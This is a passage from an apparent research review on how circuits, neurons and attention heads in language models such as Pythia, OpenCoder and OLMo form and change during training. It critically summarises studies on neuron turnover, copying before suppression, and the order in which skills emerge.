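|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02–0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03–0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10–0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats means the right token gets about a third less probability than after a random removal. Wilam concludes that reliance grows until the end of training. The evidence for this is stronger for the first 84 billion tokens than for the rest, because the last two intervals overlap almost entirely and the counts in the last two columns are the same. The carriers also matter less than one might expect from their number, since for half of the constructs at least one random set did as much damage.

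The set of neurons carrying each construct never stopped changing. At the start of the record, 54% of a construct's neurons changed within 1,000 steps, after subtracting the noise. By 84 billion tokens this had fallen to 19%. Later checkpoints are further apart, so Wilam compared pairs 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart. Over that distance, the change fell from 40% to 30%, still nearly twice the noise.

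### Could the analysis have missed a settling date?

Before looking at the data, Wilam wrote down nine predictions and the hypothesis that most carrier sets would settle. The original rule for finding a settling date gave one for 12 constructs, but all 12 dates fell at the same late checkpoint. Carrier sets overlap more when checkpoints are closer together, and near the end of training only nearby checkpoints are left to compare, so the sets looked stable. After Wilam tightened the rule to prevent this, no construct had a settling date.

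A stricter rule might also miss real settling. To check this, Wilam altered the measured series so that the carriers stopped changing at a known date, then applied the rule to 338 altered series for each date. The rule detected at least 99% of abrupt stops at every date from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It did equally well on gradual stops up to 500 billion tokens, but detected none at 1 trillion or later. It never gave a date for an unaltered series.

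The data therefore rule out that the carriers settled abruptly during most of the run or gradually during its first quarter. If they began to settle gradually after the first quarter, the data would look the same as if they never settled. Wilam corrected the rule after seeing the data, so the rule is a weaker test of the original hypothesis. But the remaining 30% change over 20,000 to 30,000 steps does not depend on the rule.

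### Removing the old carriers

The change in the top 5% would be unimportant if the model still depended on the original carriers at the end of training. Wilam tested this by removing from the final model the neurons measured as carriers at 84 billion tokens. Only 14% of those neurons were still carriers.

Removing the old set raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. This effect was 0.28 nats smaller than the effect of removing the current set, so the model had shifted much of its reliance to other neurons. Wilam correctly concludes that the old set can't be distinguished from a random one, but the old set may still have some of its original function. The test covered only 14 constructs, and for 10 of them removing the old set did more damage than removing random neurons did on average.

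Neurons left a set about 18 million times and later returned in 57% of cases, usually after about 10,000 steps. Among comparable neurons that were also outside the set at the time, 17% joined it later. Most departures involved a larger drop in response than noise could explain, so these changes aren't just neurons hovering around the 5% cutoff. However, the full set never came back. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with the model using a changing selection of them.

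### Why neurons might keep changing after learning

One of several causes Wilam considers is random noise in training. In a 2023 analysis of two-layer networks by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, this noise keeps moving the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. This explanation predicts a steady rate of change while the learning rate is constant, and slower change for common constructs than for rare ones. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant throughout the main record, but the change slowed, and common constructs changed as fast as rare ones.

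The movement of the weights also differs from pure noise. If each step moved a weight in a random direction, the typical distance after D steps would be about

distance ≈ η√D

where η is the learning rate. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved about 65% of this distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training and about 30% late in training. The steps increasingly cancelled out, as if something confined the weights to a shrinking region.

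Wilam prefers the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves the model among them. This fits the stable loss and the returning neurons. But Wilam proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why the region shrinks. As a test, Wilam suggests training the same model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

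### Factual recall: attention heads change role

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed factual recall in OLMo-7B through 40 snapshots between training steps 5,000 and 200,000, plus the final model. They used 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the director of *The Godfather*. For each fact, they traced the prediction backwards through the network and kept the attention heads and MLP blocks whose contributions exceeded a threshold.

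They sorted these components into four groups by how widely the model used them. General components contribute throughout the sentence, while entity components contribute mainly to the subject and the answer. Relation-answer components contribute to answers of one type, such as capitals. Answer-specific components contribute to the answers for only a few facts.

| Attention heads | First snapshot | Final model |
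|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

The number of active heads nearly quadrupled, whereas the number of neurons controlling agreement in Pythia fell. The counts aren't directly comparable, because Hakimi and colleagues counted heads that contribute to a prediction but didn't test how many are necessary for it. Still, the factual circuit shows no sign of becoming sparser.

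Accuracy reached 80% on facts about places by step 25,000 and on facts about people by step 70,000, but heads kept changing roles after that. The general heads stayed fairly similar to those of the final model throughout, and heads in layers 10 to 18 switched roles less than those in earlier or later layers. Inactive heads often became answer-specific and then inactive again, while specialised heads tended to take on broader roles.

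The answer-specific heads changed most. Hakimi and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 between the final set and the set in the previous snapshot. Such a low figure is less surprising given the gap between the two snapshots. The earlier one is at step 200,000 and training ended at about step 652,000, so the comparison spans more than two-thirds of the run. The category's definition also makes it unstable. Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, and a head that contributes to more than about 10% of their answers moves into a broader category, so a small change on one or two facts can change a head's role.

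The 32 MLP blocks looked much steadier, and most were general throughout. Many became relation-answer components around steps 35,000 to 40,000, but blocks rarely stayed specialised for long. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that a whole block is a coarse unit. Each block in OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the important ones could change without affecting the block's role.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

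The neurons involved in a task seem to keep changing during training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, ranked individual neurons in OLMo-7B and OLMoE on 906 examples, including capitals, antonyms and the typical colour of a fruit's inside. OLMo-7B is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through eight.

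They defined the importance of a neuron v as

I(v) = log p(w | x + output_v) − log p(w | x)

where w is the right answer, x is the residual stream and output_v is what the neuron adds to it. They then compared the top 1% of neurons at neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMo-7B the Jaccard similarity peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and had fallen to 4.9% by step 600,000. In OLMoE it reached 44.2% by step 1.2 million. For two sets of equal size, a Jaccard similarity of J means that they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members. The last pair of sets therefore shared about 9% of their neurons in OLMo-7B and 61% in OLMoE.

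The dense model, OLMo-7B, still depended heavily on whichever neurons were important at the time. Removing the top 1% cut the share of examples with the right answer among the model's ten best guesses by 96% on average, compared with 35% in OLMoE. OpenCoder also depended on its current neurons as they changed, but far less heavily.

Wang and colleagues attribute OLMoE's stability to its architecture, but the two models differ in other ways. OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics, and it uses far fewer weights per token. The researchers acknowledge the difference in training text. Routing might also raise the overlap. If OLMoE sends the same facts to the same experts at both checkpoints, the important neurons come from a smaller pool, and more of them will match by chance.

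The changes over time are also harder to interpret than the comparison between models. In OLMoE, the similarity first rose to 27%, dipped to 17.1% at step 200,000 and then rose again, which Wang and colleagues interpret as exploration, refinement and consolidation. But their checkpoints appear to be about 100,000 steps apart after step 100,000 and closer together before it. In Wilam's data, overlap falls as the distance between checkpoints grows, so the dip may reflect the wider spacing.

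### Loss-critical channels in OLMo 2

A dense model can also keep a larger share of its most important neurons. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, scored the neurons in OLMo 2 7B, which they call channels, by their estimated effect on the model's loss on ordinary text:

LP_i = ½ × average of (u_i × s_i)²

Here u_i is the neuron's activation and s_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to it.

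Cherilyn and Safaai examined ten checkpoints between about 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens. The top 1% of neurons in each layer held 18.6% of the total score at the first checkpoint and 71.7% at the last. The Jaccard similarity between each checkpoint's top 1% and the final top 1% rose from 0.5%, the level expected by chance, to 46.7% at the second-to-last checkpoint, where the two sets shared about 64% of their neurons. Cherilyn and Safaai note that the concentration settled earlier than the choice of neurons, so the model relied heavily on a small set while its members were still changing.

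The sets also depend strongly on the text used to calculate the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cherilyn and Safaai compared the top 1% of neurons for Wikipedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers. The average Jaccard similarity was about 6%, so two sets shared only about 11% of their neurons. A loss-critical neuron is therefore critical for a certain kind of text, and researchers can't use this score to follow a single skill through training.

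### Semantic roles: early circuits that keep changing

Semantic roles describe how parts of a sentence relate to an event. After "The courier delivered the package to the", a model should predict a destination, such as "office". If "to the" becomes "with the", it should predict an instrument, such as "truck". In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used such pairs to find circuits in Pythia 1B. At each checkpoint, they kept the 200 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores.

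They recorded when ablating a circuit first consistently harmed performance, and when its most important heads and MLP blocks stopped changing much. The second date required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints:

| Role | Ablation first harmful | Components stable |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Step 32 | Step 128 |
| Location | Step 128 | Step 128 |
| Time | Step 512 | Step 5,000 |
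| Beneficiary | No clear date | Step 50,000 |

In Aljaafari and colleagues' data, the model needs the circuits for instrument and time before they take shape, and for location the two dates are the same. This contradicts their claim that the circuits take shape before the model needs them. The earliest dates are also doubtful, because Pythia 1B has trained on only about 67 million tokens by step 32 and its predictions are still close to simple word frequencies. Any harm from ablation at that point may have little to do with semantic roles.

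The connections kept gaining and losing importance until the end of training, and faithfulness rose and fell. For the beneficiary role, it spiked at step 50,000 and then dropped sharply. Aljaafari and colleagues describe gradual refinement without sudden transitions, partly because the estimated dates of any transition had very wide confidence intervals. Noisy measurements could also produce wide intervals, so the smooth changes in circuit size are better evidence. By the end, the top 20 of the model's 144 heads and MLP blocks held about 90% of the attribution score.

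### Why do the agreement neurons persist?

Because the studies measure overlap in different ways, it helps to convert their results to the share of an earlier set that is still in a later one:

| Skill and model | Neurons in the earlier set | Distance between the two sets | Share still present | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Pythia 1B | 21 | 262 billion tokens | 86% | Under 1% |
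| Python grammar, OpenCoder-1.5B | 7,373 | 210–420 billion tokens | About 31% | 5% |
| Factual recall, OLMo-7B | Top 1% | Last two checkpoints | 9% | 1% |
| Factual recall, OLMoE | Top 1% | Last two checkpoints | 61% | 1% |
| General text, OLMo 2 7B | Top 1% | Last two checkpoints | 64% | 1% |

The OpenCoder figure starts at 84 billion tokens and includes measurement noise. Even without the noise, fewer than half of the carriers would remain. The agreement figure benefits from a larger final set of 31 neurons. Its Jaccard similarity is 0.53, not far above OLMo 2's 0.47 and OLMoE's 0.44. The agreement neurons therefore aren't exceptionally stable, and the low figures for OpenCoder and OLMo-7B need more explanation.

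One possible reason is that Wilam chose neurons by their response, while Yao and colleagues chose them by their effect on the verb. Many of Wilam's carriers may have little influence on the next token, so training could replace them without making predictions worse. However, Wang and colleagues also selected neurons by their effect on the answer and found the lowest overlap of all in OLMo-7B. Their score counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it would miss a neuron that acts mainly through later layers, as the plural detectors in the agreement circuit do. Selecting neurons by their effect therefore does not guarantee that they persist, but the type of effect may matter.

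The size of the set is another possible explanation. A few strong neurons could persist while thousands of weaker ones enter and leave the set. Wilam tried six cutoffs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons. At every cutoff, the sets changed at nearly the same rate and no construct settled. This counts against size as the main reason, but even the smallest set is about 35 times as large as the agreement set. Only a test with a few dozen neurons per construct would show whether OpenCoder has a stable core.

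The learning rate could also matter, because smaller steps should move the weights less. In a separate branch of OpenCoder's training, the learning rate fell and the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly. But the mix of training text changed at the same time, so either change could be responsible. Pythia's learning rate also falls during training, but this can't fully explain why its agreement neurons persist. The set had already changed very little between step 18,000 and step 50,000, which is about a third of the way through the run.

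The tasks also differ. Agreement is one rule that applies to very many sentences, while the factual-recall sets pool hundreds of separate associations. A change in a few of those associations could alter the set without affecting the others. This might explain OLMo-7B's low overlap, but not OpenCoder's, because a `for` loop is also a single, common rule.

Wilam regards the code and agreement results as compatible, because one study measured 7,373 responsive neurons and the other a few dozen influential ones. The two studies' results also agree on turnover at a coarser level, since the most important attention heads for agreement changed in every run. But no one has applied both methods to the same model. Researchers could look for the smallest set of neurons that controls the colon after a `for` loop in OpenCoder, and measure the top 5% of neurons that respond to plural subjects in Pythia.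 If the small sets persisted in both models while the large ones changed, the method of selection would explain most of the difference. If OpenCoder's small sets changed too, the difference would have to come from the model, its training or the task.

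## The order in which the parts of one skill appear

The parts of a skill can appear at different times, so a model may fail a test at a checkpoint where some of the parts it needs already work. In small transformers that learn to turn statements into questions, a subnetwork can follow the correct grammatical rule while the full model still gets 95% of the test questions wrong. In Pythia, heads that copy names become active before the head that keeps the model from choosing the wrong name, and for a while the model does worse than guessing. The order is fairly well established in both cases, but it is much less clear whether one part has to come first.

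### Two rules that fit the same sentences

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch to form questions. The statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb. They disagree about "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

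| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Word-order | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

Every question in the training data fits both rules. The models saw statements like the one about the singing walrus only in a task that required repeating them unchanged. The test consisted of 10,000 such statements, and Ahuja and colleagues scored only the first word of each question. A model that follows the word-order rule scores 0% on this test but 100% on statements like those it was trained to turn into questions.

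The models had six layers with eight attention heads each and trained for 300,000 steps. They mastered the kind of statement they were trained on early. Their test scores improved much later, reaching an average of about 75% over five seeds, with some seeds reaching 100%. From these scores alone, one would conclude that the models learned the hierarchical rule late.

### Pruning for each rule

To look for the rules inside the model, Ahuja and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, froze its weights and learned a mask over its 48 attention heads. Heads outside the mask output zero, and the MLP blocks stay in place. They ran the search with three different objectives. These are the results at step 15,000:

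| What the search rewarded | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search (full model) | 30% |
| Right answers on the training data | 23% |
| Right answers on 100 examples that need the hierarchical rule | 100% |
| Right answers on the training data, wrong answers on those 100 examples | 0% |

The first search removed about 80% of the heads without hurting accuracy on the practised kind of statement. The last search found a subnetwork that still scored 100% on those statements, so it behaved as the word-order rule predicts.

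A subnetwork for the word-order rule first appeared at about step 6,000, and one for the hierarchical rule at about step 9,000. At step 9,000, the hierarchical subnetwork scored 100%, while the full model scored 5%. Both subnetworks could still be extracted throughout the last two-thirds of training, when the full model had come much closer to following the hierarchical rule.

A subnetwork can greatly outperform the full model early in training, even though its weights are unchanged. Such a large advantage is also suspicious, because the search for the subnetwork might have created the rule rather than found it in the model.

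### Did the search create the hierarchical rule?

All three searches failed on networks with random weights, so a mask over 48 heads can't produce either rule in an untrained network. A search might still assemble either rule from a trained network's general knowledge of sentences.

Changing the training data gives a better control. Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000. The full model then passed the test within a few thousand steps, and the search could no longer find a word-order subnetwork, even with 128 combinations of search settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the word-order rule, the search for a hierarchical subnetwork failed. These networks had learned a lot about the same kinds of sentences, so if the search could build a missing rule from general knowledge, it should have succeeded here. This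 is good evidence that the models trained on ambiguous data contained the components of both rules.

The pruning results do not show that the two subnetworks compete throughout training, although Ahuja and colleagues describe them that way. Separate searches can return overlapping sets of heads, and finding one set does not show that it suppresses the other. One could test for competition by ablating the heads that only the word-order subnetwork uses and checking whether the full model switches to the hierarchical rule sooner.

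Models with four or 16 heads per layer gave similar results, but models with one head per layer did not. On average, the searches found neither subnetwork in the one-head models, even though the full models scored about 70% on the test, compared with about 60% for models with four heads per layer. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps each head in a one-head model performs several functions, which a mask that keeps or drops whole heads cannot separate.

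### A shared core of shallow heads

Two subnetworks can behave very differently and still share important attention heads. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found this in BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes whenever the sentences share many words works on most ordinary pairs, but it fails on trick pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". During fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early, and accuracy on trick pairs rose much later.

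The researchers pruned the finished model to 50% and 70% sparsity, using 12 seeds at each level. With half of the heads and MLP blocks masked out, every subnetwork's accuracy on ordinary pairs was within three percentage points of the full model's. On one type of trick pair, the subnetworks' accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still scored about 75% on ordinary pairs but failed nearly all the trick pairs.

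Nine of the 144 heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks. They also appeared in the subnetworks from the last checkpoint before accuracy on trick pairs began to rise. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, which is the information the shortcut depends on.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that as the model improved, the smallest subnetwork that came close to the full model on trick pairs grew sharply, while the smallest one for ordinary pairs stayed about the same size. If the model had switched from one subnetwork to a sparser one, as Merrill and colleagues' parity networks did, the number of components it needed should have fallen.

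Ablation showed that the later ability relies on the early heads. Removing one core head in layer 4 cut accuracy on pairs with swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 45.4%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, from 83.3% to 82.9%. Removing three core heads cut accuracy on the swapped pairs to 3.6%. Deleting the "shortcut" heads to make the model rely less on shortcuts would therefore lower its accuracy.

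This is causal evidence that the heads that overrule the shortcut depend on the core's output in the finished model, but it does not establish that the core had to form first. Some of the core may predate fine-tuning, since five of its nine heads also belong to the core for a second task, recognising duplicate questions. The pattern also held in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and, with some differences, in GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that much larger models may behave differently.

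### Worse than guessing at a naming task

A part of a skill can also do harm until another part arrives. *Copying Before Suppression* investigates the early dip in Pythia's accuracy on the indirect-object task, when the models prefer "John" to "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
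| Step at which it occurs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Gap at that step | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Gap at the end of training | +3.79 | +3.09 | +3.23 |

Accuracy here compares only the two names, so random guessing would score 50%. At the low point, Pythia 160M gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the right one 1.2%, and on 99% of prompts its top prediction is neither. The dip therefore reflects a preference between two unlikely words. It occurred in all nine additional runs of Pythia 160M that the researchers tested, which differed in seed, data order or starting weights. Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so the loss curve did not reveal the dip.

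### The heads that copy the wrong name

The researchers looked for heads that, at the low point, pushed the model towards the repeated name. They selected 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia 410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia 1B. Then, on sentences with new names, they replaced each selected head's output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. Averaging over many names matters because an output taken from a single sentence could introduce another name and distort the result.

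The replacement widened the gap in favour of the right name by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models. To check that the choice of heads mattered, the researchers compared the set from Pythia 160M with 200 sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention patterns and outputs. On the sentences in this comparison, the selected heads changed the gap by 1.09, while none of the other sets changed it by more than 0.06. The result was much less clear in another 160M model, which the researchers trained themselves and saved every 50 steps around the dip. The selected heads changed the gap by 0.319 in that model, and the best comparison set changed it by 0.316.

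Heads could favour the repeated name without copying it. To test for copying, the researchers changed only what the selected heads read at the first "John", replacing it with the information for the other name. In Pythia 160M, the model's score for "John" fell by 2.0 and its score for the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads copy whichever name they read.

### The head that arrives late

By the end of training, head L8 H9 in Pythia 160M attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name. Replacing the head's output with an average reduces the gap from 3.79 to 1.13, but accuracy stays at 78%, so other components help too. The share of the head's attention that goes to the second "John" rises from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000.

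Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover and copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but the newer measurements detect the effects of copying earlier than those of suppression. In the model with frequent checkpoints, the copying heads did measurable harm from step 1,800, whereas a group of suppressing heads gave measurable help only from step 6,000. These dates depend on how small an effect the test can detect, but the gap of 4,200 steps is large.

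The most informative experiment in *Copying Before Suppression* is a transplant. The researchers took the weights of the suppressing head from the end of training and put them into the same head at the low point, leaving the rest of the early model alone:

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before the transplant | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Gap after the transplant | +0.85 | +1.88 | +0.98 |
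| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Share of the improvement up to the end of training | 35% | 68% | 41% |

Transplanting eight random heads at once produced at most 11% of the improvement. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left Pythia 160M and 410M below chance, so the head did not yet perform its later function, even weakly.

A transplanted head takes its input from the early model's activations. Since it can still find and suppress the repeated name, much of the information it needs must already be available at step 1,000 or 2,000. The model fails at that point even though a large part of the later mechanism is in place.

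### How general is the dip?

There is strong evidence that the dip comes from copying without enough suppression, because replacing the copying heads' output and transplanting the suppressing head each move the model towards the right name. The full account covers only the three Pythia models above, and the researchers ran simpler tests on other models. In one test, they replaced the model's internal representation of the second "John". This changed the gap in Pythia 160M by +0.95 at the low point and by −4.12 at the end of training, so information that first misled the model later became essential. The effect also changed sign in OLMo 1B, from +0.04 to −5.14, though the early effect is tiny. In two GPT-2 models trained by another group, repetition-sensitive computation was harmful early in training, when the head that later does the suppressing still had almost no effect.

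Other skills need not follow the same course. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the researchers replaced the representation of the second noun, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". This helped the model slightly, by about the same amount throughout training (+0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end).

It is still unclear why copying comes first. The researchers suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name likely, or that the training text may determine the order. They also point out that Pythia's checkpoints around the dip are 1,000 steps apart, and that they studied fairly small models on rigid tasks.

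### Copying, withholding and retrieving labels

A third case is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, each example is a sentence followed by an arbitrary label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The model then has to label a new sentence.

In the fully trained Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, middle-layer heads store the class of each sentence at the position of its label. Later heads, which the researchers call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. A signal that some label has occurred more than once activates the readers. Without it, they mostly attend to the first token of the prompt, and the model tends not to give a label.

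The researchers then tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 on prompts with four examples. In 30 prompts two labels each occurred twice, and in another 30 every label occurred once. They measured three behaviours:

| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21 billion tokens | By 42 billion tokens |
| Usually withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315 and 839 billion | By 42 billion |
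| Prefers the label of the right class when none repeats | Never, up to 4 trillion | By 630 billion |

The first date in each column is the earliest checkpoint tested. Withholding changed greatly. In the 1B model, 60% to 73% of prompts without repeats still received a label at the first three checkpoints, compared with 3% to 17% at the last three. The third behaviour is a comparison between two labels, so a model can rank the right one above the other even when its top prediction is something else.

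The paper describes a fixed order in which copying appears first, then withholding, then retrieval by class. Neither model shows the whole sequence. In the 1B model, copying precedes withholding, but retrieval never appears. In the 7B model, retrieval comes last, but copying and withholding are both present at the first checkpoint. The evidence for retrieval is also weak, since the 7B model chose the right label for 20 of 30 prompts at 630 billion tokens (67%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 81%). Its average preference for the right label was still positive at 3.9 trillion tokens.

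These dates are for behaviours, not for the heads in the Qwen circuit, and the two may not correspond. In the finished OLMo 2 1B, ablating the 16 heads that detect repeated labels made the model give a label on 73% of prompts without repeats, up from 17%. In Qwen, the heads that detect repeated labels have the opposite role and help switch the readers on. Size alone probably doesn't explain why the 1B model never learned retrieval, because the researchers found readers and a working switch in a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion weights. A similar test on Pythia 1.4B gave no information about the order because the model stayed at chance throughout.

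### Prerequisites or training data?

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* argues that the parts appear in this order because the model must be able to copy before it has anything to withhold, and must have stored the classes before it has anything to match. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why withholding comes before retrieval, and the paper's own experiments show that retrieval can develop without withholding.

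The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial version of the task, and whether the models learned to withhold retrieval depended on the training data. In six runs, the right label was always predictable from the examples. All six models learned retrieval, but none developed a switch that depended on repeated labels. In five other runs, the right label was predictable only when a label repeated, so retrieval helped only then. Four of these models learned the task, and all four developed the switch.

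The data also affect the dip in the naming task. For *Copying Before Suppression*, the researchers trained small models on Wikipedia text and replaced a share of it with naming sentences. They tested the models on names that the naming sentences had not used:

| Share of naming sentences | Lowest accuracy after the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% |
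| 30% | No dip below chance | 75.7% |

With no naming sentences, the model finished at 28.3%. The dip at 5% and 15% appeared in all three seeds, though it was shallower than Pythia's. A brief dip at 30% could have occurred before the first test, but learning the task evidently doesn't require a long period below chance.

An even simpler task suggests why the wrong answer might come first. The model sees three symbols and usually has to repeat the last one, but if the last symbol is the same as the first, the model has to give the middle one instead. Between 90% and 98% of the examples followed the common rule. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance before the models learned them. We would expect this from Nam and colleagues' equation for sparse parity, since models learn a rule faster when it applies more often. But "copying" in this task is a rule in the data, and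 the researchers do not claim that the models learn it with the kind of heads they found in Pythia.

Copying can also persist without suppression taking over. The researchers trained two small models on ordinary web text. Both came to favour the repeated name slightly, but neither developed a strong preference for the right one, although one trained for 200,000 steps. Copying alone is therefore not enough to produce suppression, even if suppression needs copying to develop first.

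## The order in which different skills appear, across models and seeds

Language models acquire a wide range of skills in a similar order, even when they differ in size, developer and training text. The step at which a particular training run acquires a particular skill is much harder to predict, and in small models it depends heavily on the seed. Two skills still usually appear in the same order if, on average, models acquire them far apart in training. But a consistent order does not show that later skills build on earlier ones. Showing that requires evidence about the subnetworks behind the skills, which is still limited.

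### Ninety-one tasks in four model families

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in an order that is stable across models, with simple skills before the skills that combine them. The researchers wrote 91 tasks to test it. The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

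The researchers list nine models with 410 million to 13 billion weights: three each from Pythia and OLMo 2, one from OLMo 3, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal. Their main comparison adds Pythia 2.8B, which makes 45 pairs of models. They define a task's point of emergence as the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80%.

Every model learned early to copy and to answer simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. Changing a letter's case came next, then changing a word's form, then translation. Harder reasoning and most of the chained tasks came last or did not appear at all.

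The researchers compared models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models acquire the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average over the 45 pairs was 0.81, with a range from 0.64 to 0.93. Some pairs show what the agreement depends on:

| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 |
| Amber and Crystal | 0.87 |
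| OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 |
| Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B | 0.64 |

Amber and Crystal acquire skills in a similar order, although Amber trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. The order therefore probably does not come from the sequence of documents in one dataset. Model size seems to matter more than model family, since the order in OLMo 2 1B is closer to that in a Pythia model of similar size than to that in the larger OLMo 2 model.

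The correlations partly measure which tasks a model can learn. The researchers treat all the tasks that a model never learns as emerging at the same time, just after training ends. If two small models both fail the same 30 tasks, those failures count as agreement in order. This might explain why the correlations are so high between models of similar size.

The definition of emergence makes a large difference too. The researchers repeated the comparison with other definitions on 36 pairs:

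| Emergence means reaching | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60–0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09–0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08–0.77 |

The researchers explain the drop by noting that a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy passes the third test at 5%. This is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds. But a relative threshold also assigns a date to many tasks that the model never masters, so shared failures no longer raise the correlation.

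The checkpoints are also too far apart to order the earliest skills. In a trillion-token run, neighbouring checkpoints are about 50 billion tokens apart, but Pythia models learn subject-verb agreement within about 4 billion tokens.

### Do composite tasks follow their parts?

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three cases before both. "No earlier" includes ties, which are common when checkpoints are so far apart. The researchers do not explain how 38 composite tasks give 76 cases.

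Composite skills usually appear after their parts, but this is weaker evidence that the parts are prerequisites than it seems, because errors compound. Suppose a model gets the "-ing" form right 90% of the time and capital letters right 88% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right about 79% of the time. It then misses the 80% threshold on the composite task, even though it passes both parts and has nothing left to learn about combining them. Comparing composite accuracy with the product of the parts' accuracies would show whether combining them is a separate skill.

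All three composites that emerged before both of their parts involve finding a first letter. The simple version of that task asks for the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. The simple task may therefore be harder than the composites, which would explain why it emerged later.

The researchers say that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not how a model solves them. They cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found that language models solve some composed tasks step by step and others directly. A model that goes straight from "run" to "RUNNING" might not use its ability to form "running". Michaud and colleagues' parity experiment is better evidence of dependence, because networks trained without the basic skills never learned the combined one.

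### Function vectors and held-out learning curves

The researchers also looked for a relation between a task's learning curve and the model's internal activity. They used function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A prompt might contain several examples like "hello → bonjour", followed by a new English word. Just before the model answers, its activations must contain some information about the task, since the new word alone does not say what to do with it. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to each word:

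v(task) = average over correctly answered prompts of Σ a_h(x)

Here a_h(x) is the output of attention head h on prompt x, and the sum covers a few heads with a large effect on the task. For some models, the researchers used the whole residual stream after one layer instead. A function vector can make a model perform the task even on a prompt without examples.

To predict a composite task's learning curve, they left that task out and measured how close its vector was to every other task's:

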